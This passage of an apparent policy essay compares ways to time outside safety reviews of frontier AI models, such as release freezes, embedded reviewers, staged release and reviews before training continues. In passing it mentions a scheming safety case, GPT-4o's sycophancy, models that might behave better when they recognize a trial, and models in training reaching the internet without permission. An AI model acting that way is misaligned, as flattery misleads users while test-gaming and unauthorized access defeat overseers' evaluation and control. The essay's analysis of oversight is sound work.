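In all these cases the developer decided what to change and when to release. Sometimes a review comes too late even to inform the decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR published this on 5 November, 113 days later, when it had already published its pre-deployment evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The finding could not affect what Anthropic did in July, though it could influence how the company applied the threshold to later models.

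Casper and colleagues want formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in other regulated industries. The easiest first step would be to require a named executive to reply in writing, before release, to every finding that the reviewer considered serious. The reply would go to the body that decides on release. The company could still reject a finding, but it would have to say so in the reply.

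### Three ways to time a review

#### Freeze the system for a fixed period

If the developer has to leave the final version unchanged for, say, 20 business days before release, every test and objection applies to the system that the public will receive. A fixed period also prevents schedule delays from shortening the review. SecureBio lost one of its five days with OpenAI's Astra model, and a binding minimum would have delayed the release instead.

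A company with three major releases a year would have finished models waiting for a total of 12 weeks, though its engineers could work on the next model meanwhile. Faults found during review are a greater difficulty, because if every repair restarts the clock, the developer has a strong reason to insist that a fault is harmless. A compensatory review of the repair would be a better rule than another 20 days.

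A freeze helps reviewers stay independent because they can work from their own offices and don't need a long relationship with the developer. It also offers the most protection when a release is irreversible, as when a company publishes a model's weights. But it does nothing about harm from a model the company is already using internally, and someone outside the company has to be able to enforce it.

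#### Put reviewers inside development

An embedded reviewer can learn about a change to the system on the day engineers make it. The reviewer can also ask why a training run behaved strangely, inspect data that no outside test would reveal, and study models that the company never releases. By the time the final version exists, the reviewer has already examined most of the safety case's argument.

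This takes a lot of skilled people's time. If Apollo's six researchers work full time for four months, one pilot will take 24 person-months, six times as much as the review of DeepMind's scheming case took. Few organizations can supply such teams, and rules that stop an evaluator from working at two companies at once would make them even scarcer.

The main weakness of embedded review is its limited independence. Embedded reviewers need the company's goodwill every day and may come to see its problems as its staff do. They may also end up judging repairs they suggested, so a separate reviewer should sign the final conclusion, using the embedded team's records. An embedded team may see irreversible harm coming before anyone else outside the company could, but it can only warn the company unless it also has a way to stop work.

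#### Release in stages and correct from experience

The case for staged release is that some faults appear only in real use. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use. If a developer releases an update to a small group of customers first, a fault harms fewer people, and the developer can withdraw the update. Staged release also avoids delaying a useful product while reviewers speculate about how people will use it.

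This is the least burdensome option, but a small trial provides little evidence about rare failures. After 100,000 conversations without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 100,000. A full release with 100 million conversations a month could still have up to about 3,000 serious failures a month. Early customers may also differ from later ones, and a model that could recognize a trial might behave better during it.

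The developer usually holds the records of what went wrong, so the review's independence is limited by outsiders' access to them. Each new stage also needs a decision rule set in advance, or release will widen on schedule whatever the earlier stages showed. Correction from experience fails when the first serious failure is irreversible, so it is a sensible way to look for sycophancy or excessive refusals but a poor way to find out whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon.

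For a hosted model, embedded reviewers could follow development so that an outside reviewer would need only a shorter freeze of the final version. Staged release could then be used to find milder, more common faults. Before a developer publishes weights, the full freeze is worth the delay.

### Deciding before training continues

A review before release comes too late if the model has already caused harm. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face supports this. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the trouble began when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission, about two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack in July.

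In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. The decision on whether to continue would then come while the developer could still change the training data, restrict the model's access or stop the run. It would also come before the company had announced a product and promised it to customers.

The reviewer would have to judge a system that doesn't exist yet, because the key claim is about what the model might become before the next review. A careful reviewer could limit approval to a set stretch of training. The conditions of approval might include a maximum amount of computing and specify which tools the model may use and which networks it can reach. If a test showed an unexpected jump in ability, the approval would end early.

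Pausing training for four of these reviews, at five days each, would also lengthen a 100-day run by a fifth, while expensive hardware stood idle or did other work. The developer could instead keep training while reviewers examined a saved checkpoint, but the reviewers would be judging an older model than the one in training. That is tolerable only if the limits already approved leave enough margin for what the model could learn in those five days.

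How much this proposal would strengthen outside review depends on who has to accept the safety case. If the developer's own staff decide, the proposal moves an internal approval earlier and gives outsiders no new power. METR's assignment at OpenAI will test part of the proposal, since METR can set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreed scope covers searches, analyses and experiments, but not a right to interrupt the run.
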